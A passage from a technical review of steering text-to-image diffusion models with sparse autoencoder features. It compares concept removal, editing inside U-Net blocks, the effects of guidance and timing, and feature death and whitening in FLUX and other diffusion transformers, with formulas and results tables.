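with $\beta = 3$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the ordinary SAE loss and $L_1$ penalises large feature values. $L_{\text{DC}}$ discourages object features from rising and falling together with style features. The concept assignment loss does most of the work:

$$L_{\text{CA}} = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{m \in T} \log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(a_m)$$

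$T$ is the set of concepts in the prompt, and $a_m$ is the value of concept $m$'s feature before the top-k step. The loss rewards a feature for being active when its concept is present but doesn't penalise it for being active elsewhere, so the other terms have to prevent that.

To remove a concept, Cassano and colleagues multiply its feature's value by a negative number wherever the value is above average, then decode. They compared this with SAeUron on object removal:

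| Measure | SAeUron | SAEmnesia |
|---|---|---|
| Target object removed | 87.16% | 94.65% |
| Other objects preserved | 85.57% | 91.39% |
| Styles preserved | 74.14% | 88.48% |
| FID (lower is better) | 124.11 | 111.16 |

A supervised SAE trained from scratch did about as well, so the gains don't just come from extra training on top of the old SAE. The gains are larger than any from supervision on LLaVA, and image quality improved a little.

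However, the effect on quality depends on how the supervision works. When Cassano and colleagues replaced the assignment loss with one that made all the features compete for each concept, FID rose to 155.17, worse than without supervision. Raising $\beta$ from 3 to 10 made the generator produce completely white images. To reduce artifacts in their sample pictures, they edited only the last 25 of the 50 denoising steps.

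The artifact counts in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* also suggest a modest benefit. SAEmnesia's artifact rate was about seven percentage points below SAeUron's. If supervision caused the difference, it prevented only a small share of the artifacts.

Features also did not always match concepts one to one. Steering one feature to remove nudity left 47 exposed body parts, as counted by a detector, compared with 18 for SAeUron, which needed 205 features. Steering two features reduced the count to 9. The cat and dog concepts still interfered with each other. In 10 of the 50 denoising steps, the same feature was the most active for both animals, as in SAeUron.

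In a preliminary test on SDXL Turbo, the supervised method SAEmnesia removed 63.63% of target objects, compared with 13.92% for an unsupervised SAE, but it preserved 45.15% of other objects, compared with 85.55%for the unsupervised SAE. The weak unsupervised removal result also isn't typical of that generator. When Baker applied SAeUron's selection procedure to unsupervised SAEs from the same research group, it removed 93.7% of target objects. The two tests used different classifiers to judge the pictures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

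### Fixing the concepts before training

The prompt-embedding method of El Harzli and colleagues relies on supervision even more, because it has no unsupervised features at all. Its loss is

$$\|X - W\sigma(Y)\|$$

where $W$ is the decoder, each column of $X$ is one prompt's embedding and each column of $Y$ is that prompt's code. A concept's block is zero unless the concept appears in the prompt, and otherwise has the same values in every prompt.

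Two prompts with the same listed concepts therefore get the same reconstruction, even if their wording differs in ways the list doesn't cover. This could explain why some edits changed other parts of the picture, since the generator receives a completely rebuilt embedding. The reliable hair-colour changes show that supervised blocks can control a simple attribute. But the experiment didn't include an unsupervised SAE for comparison or measure image quality, and El Harzli and colleagues don't claim to match the best editing methods.

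### The cost of a concept list

Supervised features cover only the concepts included in training. Cassano and colleagues tested this limit by training on half of their styles and then trying to remove the others. They removed 53.07% of the unseen styles, compared with 96.60% when training included all the styles. SAeUron removed 50.69% of the unseen styles, so supervision gave little advantage for styles outside the training set. A user who wants a new concept has to train again or look for an existing feature that responds to it, as with an ordinary SAE. The concept bottleneck SAE partly avoids this limit by keeping 30,000 unsupervised features.

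Long concept lists may also cause problems. SAEmnesia used 70 concepts, and Cassano and colleagues expect that keeping features separate would be hard with 20,000 or more. El Harzli and colleagues note that writing good lists takes human effort, though a language model might do some of it.

The features also inherit mistakes from the source of their labels. The concept bottleneck SAE gets its labels from CLIP. If CLIP matches the words "blunt edge" to knives, the feature will learn to detect knives, and an interpretability score based on CLIP may still give it a high score. CASL uses CLIP to evaluate each edited picture, so it can learn any change that CLIP recognizes as a smile. SAEmnesia takes its labels from prompts, which avoids CLIP but labels the whole picture at once, so a patch of grass behind a bear counts as "bear" in training. ESSI avoids this by using a segmentation model to mark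 where the object is.

The methods also need different amounts of computation. By Baker's count, CASL needs about 2,000 times as many operations per concept as choosing existing features with simple classifiers. SAEmnesia's training steps take about five times as long as ordinary SAE training steps, but the method needs less testing later. Because it assigns one feature to each concept, Cassano and colleagues only have to test 7 steering strengths, while SAeUron requires testing 210 combinations of strength and number of features.

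## Editing features inside U-Net denoisers

CASL, SAEmnesia and ESSI all edit activations inside a U-Net. This requires choices that editing an image embedding does not: the positions, the block, the denoising steps, and which of the two guidance passes to edit. A feature that works well with one set of choices may do nothing with another, or change the wrong thing.

### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

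SDXL Turbo's U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that bring in information from the prompt. Surkov and colleagues switched off each block in turn and kept the four that seemed to affect the pictures most. The block down.2.1 is in the half of the U-Net that shrinks the grid, mid.0 is at the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 are in the half that expands the grid.

They trained one SAE per block on the block's update, which is its output minus its input. If $u_p$ is the update at position $p$, the edit is

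$$u'_p = u_p + A_p\, d_j$$

where $A_p$ is the steering strength at that position. Usually a user draws a mask, and $A_p$ is a constant inside it and zero outside. The grid has 16 × 16 positions for a picture of 512 × 512 pixels, so each position covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels.

Adding the direction to the original update keeps the part of the update that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Surkov and colleagues chose this method after finding that replacing whole updates with their reconstructions caused what they call minor deviations in the pictures. They measured these with LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look, where 0 means identical. With ten active features per position, the down.2.1 SAE explained the most variance of the four (73.7%), yet its reconstructions changed the pictures most, with an LPIPS of 0.258. The up.0.1 SAE explained 67.1% of the variance, and its LPIPS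 was 0.145. So the picture is more sensitive to errors in some blocks than in others, and explained variance doesn't measure that sensitivity.

The blocks also have different roles. Switching off down.2.1 changed the composition, including the size, orientation and framing of objects, while switching off up.0.1 removed most colours and textures. The up.0.0 block seems to add local detail, and mid.0 has subtle effects that Surkov and colleagues found hard to describe.

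To find out how far an edit spreads, they took images that strongly activated a feature and subtracted ten times the feature's contribution wherever it was active. They then measured the average colour change per pixel, on a scale that runs to 765:

| Block | Apparent role | Change where the feature was active | Change where it was inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 148.2 | 116.0 |
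| mid.0 | Unclear | 69.2 | 32.2 |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | 105.3 | 38.4 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | 125.0 | 26.8 |

(The paper's caption gives the last two columns in the opposite order, but its text describes larger changes in the active areas, as here.)

An edit in up.0.1 mostly affects the area the user selects, but an edit in down.2.1 changes the rest of the image almost as much as the selected area, even with a mask. Using a down.2.1 feature to change one dog's fur may therefore produce a different scene, even if the feature represents fur.

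### When a texture looks like a failure

Surkov and colleagues also tried a close relative of unit-vector steering. They gave the generator an empty prompt and replaced one block's update, at every position, with a multiple of a single decoder direction:

$$u'_p = \gamma\, k\, \mu_j\, d_j$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the feature's average value when it is active, $k$ is the number of features normally active at once, and $\gamma$ adjusts the strength. Multiplying by $k$ roughly makes up for the features that the edit switches off. The strength depends on each feature's range, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues used a fixed 50. The edit also leaves the block's input unchanged and the other blocks working normally, so the generator loses much less than when one direction replaces the entire embedding.

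Steering with down.2.1 features produced meaningful pictures that were, on average, close to what the features detect. GPT-4o had written a caption for each feature from images that activated it. The average CLIP similarity between the captions and the steered pictures was 0.19, close to the 0.21 for the activating images and well above the 0.12 for random images.

With up.0.1 features, the same procedure gave pictures that looked like textures. They matched the word "texture" slightly better than a collection of real texture photographs did (0.20 against 0.18). Features from up.0.0 gave abstract pictures that Surkov and colleagues couldn't relate to the images that activate those features.

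Someone expecting an object would probably count these pictures as failures and might call some of them noisy. But when Surkov and colleagues applied up.0.1 features to small areas of an ordinary picture, the texture changed there and the rest stayed almost the same. They conclude that switching on an up.0.1 feature everywhere is a poor way to use it. Testing this block's features by applying each one to the whole grid would underrate those that work well in the right place.

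### How guidance can hide an edit

SDXL Turbo, a version of the SDXL base model trained to work in fewer steps, doesn't use classifier-free guidance by default. The base model does, so it runs one pass with the prompt and one without. Surkov and colleagues found that adding a feature in both passes makes the feature's effect disappear.

The guidance formula explains why. Suppose the edit shifts the noise estimate by the same amount $\delta$ in each pass where it is applied. If both passes include the edit, the guided estimate changes by

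$$(1+w)\,\delta - w\,\delta = \delta$$

The edit survives but isn't amplified, while the prompt's contribution is. If only the pass with the prompt includes the edit, the change is $(1+w)\,\delta$. Adding the feature in that pass and subtracting it in the other gives

$$(1+w)\,\delta + w\,\delta = (1+2w)\,\delta$$

With a guidance scale $1 + w$ of 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the three changes are 1, 7.5 and 14 times $\delta$. These figures are approximate because the two passes won't respond identically.

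Surkov and colleagues show this with a feature for tiger texture. Adding it only in the pass with the prompt produced stripes, and also subtracting it in the other pass worked best. Adding it in both passes produced no stripes, even at twice the strength. Olson and colleagues used the same idea when they pushed the prompt and the negative prompt in opposite directions.

A user who doesn't know about this could easily conclude that the tiger feature has no effect. A strength tuned for edits with the same sign in both passes could also be about 14 times too large when the signs are opposite. A steering strength is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the guidance scale and the passes edited.

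A similar cancellation can happen within one denoising step. He and colleagues describe an earlier method, Asyrp, that edits the U-Net's bottleneck while using DDIM, a sampler that can run without adding fresh noise. Each DDIM step uses the noise estimate twice, first to predict the finished picture and then to put some noise back. If an edit shifts the estimate by $\delta$, the next noisy picture changes by

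$$\left(-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\right)\delta$$

The two terms have opposite signs and nearly the same size. If $\bar\alpha$ rises from 0.50 to 0.52 in one step, they are about −0.72 and 0.69, so they sum to −0.03. Asyrp applies the edit only to the predicted picture, so it keeps the full −0.72, which is about 25 times as large. An ordinary edit can still build up over many steps, but two methods that add the same vector to the same block can have very different effects.

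### Moving features from one picture to another

Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench to compare SAE features with other ways of steering. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig. The test has four stages:

1. Generate a picture from each prompt, starting from the same random noise.
2. Use a segmentation model to mark the bunny in one picture and the pig in the other.
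3. Rank the features by how much more they contribute to the pig than to the bunny.
4. Generate the bunny picture again while adding the top pig features and subtracting the top bunny features.

For the ranking, let $s_j$ be the average value of feature $j$ inside the marked area. Its score is

$$\frac{s_j^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_i s_i^{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_j^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_i s_i^{\text{bunny}}}$$

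The benchmark covers nine kinds of edit, including changing, adding or deleting an object and changing its pose, colour or material. Surkov and colleagues checked the pictures and the marked areas by hand, keeping 296 pairs. They scored each edited picture by its CLIP similarity to the new prompt and its LPIPS distance from the original picture. A good edit raises the CLIP similarity without raising the LPIPS distance much.

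They compared SAE features with the U-Net's own neurons and with a dense direction, a steering vector made from activations without an SAE (here, the pig's activations minus the bunny's). At the same LPIPS distance, SAE features matched the new prompt better than either alternative in eight of the nine categories.

Deleting objects was the exception, because the object often reappeared somewhere else in the picture. In one example, the prompt describes a lion in a suit at a table with a laptop, and the edit is meant to remove the laptop. It makes sense that the laptop would reappear, because the generator still receives a prompt that mentions it, while the edit subtracts laptop features only where the laptop used to be. Subtracting them everywhere would show whether the features can delete the object at all.

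The style edits have a similar problem. Surkov and colleagues averaged the features over the source picture and applied the same values at every position. From an example that was meant to turn a photograph of a clown into pixel art, they concluded that style edits need fewer features and probably a lower strength.

The dense direction was still highly effective, and the SAE has trouble beating it by much. Transferring more features brings the edit closer to the full difference between the two reconstructions, which is the dense direction minus what the SAE failed to reproduce. Any advantage must therefore come from leaving some features out. This selectivity helps when someone wants the pig's snout but not its colour, but it is a smaller benefit than being able to steer at all.

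In the ranking, up.0.1 supplied the most features for colour, material, background and style, and up.0.0 supplied the most for the other categories. Few came from down.2.1, which surprised Surkov and colleagues because its features had strong effects when they edited pictures by hand. The two pictures in each pair start from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so their compositions may differ too little for composition features to rank highly.

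RIEBench doesn't measure noise separately. LPIPS rises when an edit adds grain, but also when it turns a bunny into a pig as intended. The benchmark also edits features in combination, using values taken from a real generation, so it is better evidence about copying content between pictures than about pushing one feature far beyond its normal range.

### Early steps set the layout and middle steps set the style

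The SDXL Turbo SAEs also worked on the SDXL base model, which takes 20 or more steps. There, Surkov and colleagues found that edits that started at the first step changed pictures greatly, while those that started later preserved more of the original. Features in up.0.1 began to take effect at later steps than those in down.2.1.

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) tested timing more directly. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps and trained separate SAEs on activations from the first, middle and last steps. All the edits described here were made at the U-Net's bottleneck. Early edits cover the first 40% of the process, middle edits the next 40%, and final edits the last 20%.

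The features active at the first step were already enough to predict roughly where objects would end up, although the model's own estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable at that point. The predicted areas overlapped with the real ones by about 26%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. By the middle step, the prediction was almost as accurate as it would get.

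Their first set of edits tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. Let $C$ be the set of features for the object. The edit to the update at position $p$ is

$$u'_p = \begin{cases} u_p + \beta_p \sum_{c \in C} d_c & \text{inside the chosen quarter} \\ u_p - \sum_{c \in C} d_c & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

They add directions instead of decoding an edited code because their SAEs reconstruct imperfectly. The bottleneck SAEs for the pass with the prompt explained only 50% to 63% of the variance, so decoding an edited code would have lost much of the update. Outside the quarter, the formula subtracts each feature's direction once, even where the feature was already inactive, whereas setting the feature to zero would subtract the direction multiplied by the feature's current value. So the paper isn't quite right to call the formula equivalent to setting the features to $\beta_p$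 inside the quarter and to zero elsewhere.

A single strength didn't work for every object, so they made it proportional to the length of the local code:

$$\beta_p = \beta\,\|z_p\|$$

The size of the edit at each position is proportional to the size of the SAE's code there, unlike an edit of fixed strength.

The second set of edits added one feature at every position to change the style of the whole picture to cartoon, painting, or sea and sand. The strength at each position also depended on the local code, but it was a share of a fixed total.

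Tinaz and colleagues scored the layout edits by using a segmentation model to find the object's centre. They tested ten kinds of object in all four quarters of the image. They tested the style edits on 1,000 prompts and counted an edit as a success if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to words associated with the feature.

| Steps edited | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edits that raised similarity | Average rise in similarity | LPIPS distance for style edits |
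|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Chance is 25% in the first column, so early edits usually moved the object, middle edits did only a little better than chance, and final edits did no better than chance.

The style column flatters the weaker edits, because any rise counts as a success, however small. A change unrelated to style might raise the similarity about half the time. The average rise is more informative, and it was about three times as large for middle edits as for the others. (The paper's prose swaps the early and final success rates. The figures here come from its table.)

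In the pictures, style edits made in the early steps rearranged the scene without adding the style, whatever the strength. Edits in the middle steps that were meant to move an object distorted the picture without changing its layout. One edit meant to move a large book to the top left instead turned a teacup already there into a book. Edits in the final steps changed only small details of texture, even at high strengths.

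The stages also differ in more than timing. Tinaz and colleagues set the edit strength $\beta$ to 4,000 for early layout edits, 400 for middle ones and 1,000 for final ones. Some of the drop from 80% to 35% could come from the middle edits being a tenth as strong, although they were already strong enough to distort pictures. Each stage also has its own SAE, so the features aren't identical across stages. For style, the researchers chose features from the middle SAE and looked for the closest match in the other two. The early features were also less distinct from one another.

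The cartoon edits suggest that a poor match isn't the whole explanation. Cartoon pictures also strongly activated the early cartoon feature, but turning it up didn't produce a cartoon. The feature could detect the style at a step before the network was able to produce it.

### Paths around the edit

Tinaz and colleagues suspect that early layout edits needed a very high strength because information was bypassing them. A U-Net's skip connections copy activations from the shrinking half straight to layers of matching size in the expanding half, without passing through the bottleneck. When someone edits the bottleneck to put a dog at the top left, the expanding half receives that edit together with unedited activations that still describe the old layout.

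Tinaz and colleagues also suggest that the pass without a prompt could be a leak, since it isn't edited. But within a single step, guidance amplifies a change made only to the pass with the prompt, so the skip connections are the more likely cause. Tinaz and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

The leak of unedited information through the skip connections should shrink over successive steps, because after an edited step the noisy picture already contains part of the change, and the next step's skip connections carry it along. The leak should also matter less for edits in the expanding half, where fewer skip connections remain. One could test for it directly by making the same bottleneck edit twice, once as usual and once with the skip activations replaced by those from a picture that already has the desired layout. If the second edit worked at a much lower strength, that would confirm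 the leak.

If most of an edit's strength goes into overpowering unedited copies, the picture may break down before the object moves. A better feature for "dog" wouldn't help in that case, because the block causes the problem. Tinaz and colleagues expect diffusion transformers to avoid it.

### Following a concept through the blocks

With separate SAEs, it is hard to tell whether a concept has moved or is just represented differently in two dictionaries. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained a single dictionary of 10,240 features on the same four blocks that Surkov and colleagues used, across all 50 steps of SDXL. Small adapters correct for the differences between blocks, and the encoder receives the step number.

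For most concepts, down.2.1 remained the most active of the four blocks, but its share generally fell during denoising while the shares of mid.0 and up.0.1 grew. The leading features changed too. In down.2.1, the overlap between a concept's top five features and those at the start fell from 0.746 to 0.485. This is compatible with Surkov and colleagues' finding that features stay similar from one step to the next, because they can still drift slowly over the whole process. An edit that uses the same block and feature for all 50 steps may therefore target the concept well at the start but poorly by the end.

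Lei and Yao removed objects by subtracting each block's top ten features for the concept, and they capped the change at each step. When they erased a horse or a motorcycle, a person with much the same shape sometimes appeared in its place. They attribute this to the layout, which forms early and tends to persist. Erasing a green truck left green in the background where the truck had been. In both cases the edit removed the object, but other parts of the generation still determined what filled the gap.

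Styles were harder to remove, and timing doesn't seem to be the main reason. Raising the number of features per block from 10 to 50 weakened styles such as cyberpunk and Van Gogh but didn't fully remove them. When Lei and Yao tested the same prompts they had used to find the features, most of the styles largely disappeared. They conclude that the difficulty is finding the right features, because a style is spread across colour, light, texture and composition. The evidence is example pictures, with no count of artifacts.

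### Features that change from step to step

In the methods so far, each feature has one decoder direction throughout the denoising process. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, gave each feature a separate direction at each of six points in that process. They worked at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Neighbouring steps have similar activations, so an SAE trained on the whole series would spend many features on content that simply carries over. To avoid this, Yeung and colleagues first predict each activation $a_i$ from the previous one with a linear formula, and keep only the part it misses:

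$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The SAE then learns to reconstruct the first activation and all the later $r_i$ together. (This $r_i$ is the error of the linear prediction, not the SAE's reconstruction residual.) If $d_{j,i}$ is the part of feature $j$'s decoder direction that belongs to point $i$, the direction to add to the activation there is

$$f_{j,i} = W_i\, f_{j,i-1} + d_{j,i}$$

A feature whose only non-zero part is at the third point adds nothing before that point. After it, the linear formula carries the feature's effect forward, in a direction that changes with the activations.

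This ties features to particular moments in generation. For 64% of them, at least three-fifths of the new information was concentrated between two neighbouring points, compared with 4% when the SAE was trained on unprocessed activations. To test whether this timing is meaningful, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation, at one of four known steps. The five features that changed most identified the right step in 60% of cases, compared with 25% for the SAE trained on unprocessed activations, which is the same as guessing.

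Better timing information didn't clearly improve steering. Using the pairs from RIEBench, Yeung and colleagues took the difference between the two pictures' codes, turned it into a series of directions, and added these to the marked area in the pass with the prompt. They then compared the methods at the same average LPIPS distance from the original. These are the gains in CLIP similarity to the new prompt at a distance of 0.25:

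| Method | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the unpredicted part, whole series | 0.337 | 0.195 to 0.489 |
| Separate SAE for each point, ordinary activations, 10 active features | 0.387 | 0.228 to 0.530 |
| One ordinary dictionary shared by all points | 0.204 | 0.031 to 0.371 |
| Dense direction, no SAE | 0.319 | 0.157 to 0.486 |

The new method clearly outperformed the shared dictionary but did not differ clearly from the other methods. The dense direction did about as well as the best SAEs, much as in Surkov and colleagues' tests. But Yeung and colleagues applied the full difference between two codes, so the SAEs could not benefit from selecting a few features. The experiment also doesn't show whether turning up one well-timed feature works better than turning up an ordinary one.

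The new SAE also explained less of the variance in the activations than the one trained on the unprocessed series (47% against 58%), but it steered about as well. This is consistent with the edit keeping the reconstruction residual.

### Bad timing or a bad feature?

If a feature that failed works after someone moves the edit, the failure came from the edit's timing or location. The tiger texture is a clear case, because it appeared as soon as Surkov and colleagues changed the guidance passes. The evidence for up.0.1 is nearly as good, since its features produced bare textures when applied across a whole picture but sensible local changes inside a mask.

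The stage results from Tinaz and colleagues are weaker evidence about timing, since the SAE and the strength changed along with it. But Yeung and colleagues showed that timing matters even without a feature edit. They replaced the whole prompt after about 9, 19, 29 or 39 of the 50 steps and measured the change in the marked area. In nine out of ten pairs, the LPIPS distance was no more than about 0.63 for the earliest switch and 0.04 for the latest. If a completely new prompt barely changes the picture after step 39, we shouldn't expect editing one feature that late to change it much more, however well the feature matches its concept.

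Edits can still fail even when made at a good time and place. Lei and Yao seem to have had trouble with styles because the right features were hard to find, and the person may have replaced the horse partly because features for related concepts overlap.

Most of the mistimed edits in these studies were too weak or changed the wrong thing. The main exception was trying to move objects during the middle steps, which distorted the pictures. None of the studies measured how often steering produced grain, so they can't show how much grain better timing would prevent.

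The timing and location of the edit are also poor explanations for the noise in Kulkarni and colleagues' unCLIP images. The generator normally receives the edited image embedding at every step and applies it to the whole image, so the edit can't arrive too late or miss the intended region. The U-Net's skip connections can't carry an unedited copy of the embedding either, because the generator never receives one.

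## Editing features inside diffusion transformers

FLUX, SANA and PixArt, the diffusion transformers in the studies below, lack the skip connections that link a U-Net's shrinking half to its expanding half. Each block adds an update to the residual stream, which holds a running vector for every position in the picture. (This is unrelated to the SAE's reconstruction residual.) Tinaz and colleagues suspected that in U-Nets, an unedited copy of a position can bypass the edit. That can't happen in these transformers, because an edit to the stream stays there for all later blocks. But the prompt and the unedited positions still influence the edited ones through attention.

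### Why most features died in FLUX

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, a 12-billion-parameter text-to-image model that can generate an image in one step. They worked mainly on block 18, the last block that processes the image and the prompt as separate streams. Later tests support that choice. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) removed this block's update, and details such as curly hair, facial expressions and seasons no longer followed the prompt.

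With ordinary training, more than 99% of the features died, with or without an auxiliary loss meant to revive them. The SAEs still explained over 60% of the variance, because most of it lies in a few dozen directions, and fewer than 1,000 live features were enough to cover those directions.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two causes of such mass deaths. One is a large average activation. Before training, a feature with encoder weights $w$ responds to an activation $v$ with

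$$w \cdot v = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(v-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. The first term is the same for every input. If it is large and negative, the feature can never switch on. If it is large and positive, the feature is always on and takes one of the $k$ places from features that would respond to the content. Simon and colleagues measure the problem by $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviations of the activation's entries. For a top-k SAE with $n$ features, the share that starts out dead is roughly

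$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right) - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. With 8,192 features, 64 of them active, and $\gamma = 10$, the formula gives about 98%.

Across 454 model-layer combinations, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of features that never reached the top $k$ was 0.89. Training can revive some of these features, but at high $\gamma$ the SAE's offset takes too long to learn the average. The usual auxiliary loss doesn't speed this up, and it gives no training signal to features whose response is always negative. Subtracting the average from the start solves the problem.

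The other cause of dead features is variance concentrated in very few directions, because only features aligned with those directions can reach the top $k$. In one genome model, 4 of 4,096 directions accounted for 99% of the variance. Subtracting the average still left about 58% of features dead after training. Whitening eliminated the dead features that this concentration had caused at the start of training.

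FLUX may have both problems. Shabalin and colleagues measured concentrated variance in its activations, and *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) reports extremely large values in two fixed entries of them. In the diffusion transformers it examined, such values varied little across an image compared with their average, a pattern that produces a high $\gamma$.

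### What whitening changes

Shabalin and colleagues' remedy deals with both causes at once, so it can't show which mattered more. They rotate each activation onto its principal directions with a matrix $P$, subtract the average $m$ of each component, and divide by its standard deviation $s$:

$$\tilde v = \frac{Pv - m}{s}$$

The SAE trains on $\tilde v$, and the inverse transformation turns its output back into an ordinary activation. Training this way brought the share of dead features below 30%. Standardising the entries without rotating them worked about as well, probably because the dominant directions largely coincide with single entries.

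Whitening also makes an error of one standard deviation add the same amount to the SAE's reconstruction loss in every direction. The SAE can therefore no longer achieve a low loss while reconstructing low-variance directions poorly.

It also affects the size of an edit. A decoder direction $\tilde d_j$ in the whitened space corresponds to

$$d_j = P^\top(s \odot \tilde d_j)$$

in the generator, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If one feature lies along a component with a standard deviation of 100 and another along a component with a standard deviation of 1, their directions have equal length in the SAE but differ a hundredfold in the generator. Both edits are equally large relative to normal variation, but the first could still be more harmful if the generator is sensitive to that component.

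Some evidence suggests that image quality is sensitive to changes in the largest channels. Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, zeroed the channels with the largest average values in five transformers, including FLUX.1 Schnell. Image quality collapsed, while zeroing the same number of small channels had little effect. Zeroing channels in the picture's stream did more damage than zeroing them in the prompt's stream.

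Shabalin and colleagues wondered whether the dominant directions held noise or position information. Turri and colleagues found that in FLUX.2-klein, a newer model, the 12 largest channels roughly outlined the main subject. According to *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025), the size of these large values in FLUX depends mainly on the denoising step rather than the text. An edit that disturbs these values could plausibly damage a picture regardless of the concept it was meant to add, but none of these studies tested this with SAE features.

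### An anime feature that needs a cartoon

Shabalin and colleagues steered FLUX by adding a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream within a rectangle of the image. The result often matched the images that activate the feature, but only if the prompt suited the feature. A feature for anime style changed images generated from the prompt "A cartoon" but not those generated from "A person". The researchers suggest that a feature in a later layer does little unless it relates to what the earlier layers have produced.

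Steering at all seven denoising steps caused noticeable artifacts, so the researchers steered only the first five. The network may have cleaned up the picture during the last two. The SAEs were also trained only on one-step generation, where the input is pure noise, so their features may not suit the late steps well. The edit probably wasn't too large for the late activations, since activations in FLUX grow during generation and a fixed vector becomes smaller relative to them. Skipping two early steps instead of two late ones would show whether the timing or the total amount of steering caused the artifacts.

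Subtracting a feature worked in some cases, but it could remove only small details and needed much more complex prompts. The paper's evidence for steering is a set of example pictures, with no success rate or quality score.

Shabalin and colleagues also used Gemini to describe each feature from the images that activated it most, and then to check the descriptions. SAE features scored higher than the model's own neurons, and about the same as features from a rival method that uses stored activations as its dictionary. When inspected by eye, the rival method's features mostly captured colours, textures and regions, while the SAE had more features for objects such as hats and faces. The score doesn't reflect this difference, which matters for edits such as adding a hat.

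### From "red dress" to a feature

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, choose features without writing descriptions. They use SigLIP 2, a pair of image and text encoders similar to CLIP, to match a user's request to the image patches that activate each feature:

1. Generate 10,000 pictures and find where each feature is most active in each one.
2. Keep the 64 pictures with the highest values, and cut out a small patch around each location. Drop any feature that is active in fewer than 64 pictures.
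3. Encode the patches with SigLIP 2 and average the results, giving more weight to patches with higher activation. This gives each feature $i$ a vector $v_i$, scaled to length 1.
4. Encode the user's request as text, and pick the feature whose $v_i$ has the highest cosine similarity to it.

The last step has two versions. Direct matching uses the embedding $t(q)$ of the whole request $q$. Contrastive matching first subtracts the embedding of a reference phrase:

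$$r = \frac{t(q) - t(q_{\text{base}})}{\|t(q) - t(q_{\text{base}})\|}$$

For "red dress", the reference is "dress", or the competing description if the prompt already gives the dress another colour.

An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose the embedding space has one axis for redness and one for dresses. "Red dress" is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and "dress" is $(0, 1)$. One feature responds to dresses of any colour, with $v = (0, 1)$, and another responds to red things, with $v = (1, 0)$. Direct matching scores the dress feature 0.8 and the red feature 0.6, so it picks the dress feature, which is useless for a picture that already has a dress. Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" leaves $(0.6, -0.2)$, or about $(0.95, -0.32)$ after scaling. The red feature now scores 0.95 and the dress feature −0.32.

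This method selects features by what activates them, but Arad and colleagues showed in language models that a feature activated by a concept doesn't always produce that concept. Xu and colleagues therefore tested the chosen features by steering with them.

### A thousand edits with one feature each

Their edit adds the chosen feature's direction at every denoising step, but only within the target object, which a segmentation model outlines:

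$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u$$

Here $h_{t,p}$ is the activation at step $t$ and position $p$, and $M_p$ is 1 inside the object and 0 outside. $\hat u$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and $R(t)$ is the typical length of an activation at that block and step, measured on 200 unedited pictures. A strength of $\rho = 0.15$ therefore adds a vector 15% as long as a typical activation, whichever SAE the feature comes from. The formula also keeps the reconstruction residual.

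The benchmark has 1,000 cases, made up of 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. The concepts cover colour, material, pattern, appearance and shape or state, such as turning a closed umbrella into an open one. In half the contexts, the prompt specifies something that conflicts with the request. Xu and colleagues measured two things:

- Target gain is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between the object's part of the picture and the request.
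- Outside change is the LPIPS distance from the unedited picture, measured outside the object.

They trained 150 SAEs on two one-step generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, covering five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the input. The steering tests used the 15 SAEs from the middle layer of each generator. They also tried the SANA-Sprint SAEs on SANA, its slower teacher model. For comparison, they steered with a dense direction, the average activation of the object in a picture made from the target prompt minus its average in the original. These are the target gains, in thousandths:

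| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct matching, average of 15 SAEs | 21.8 | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| Contrastive matching, average of 15 SAEs | 30.6 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
| Contrastive matching, best SAE | 33.4 | 22.6 | 30.0 |
| Dense direction | 38.8 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| New picture from the target prompt | 37.9 | 36.4 | 39.3 |

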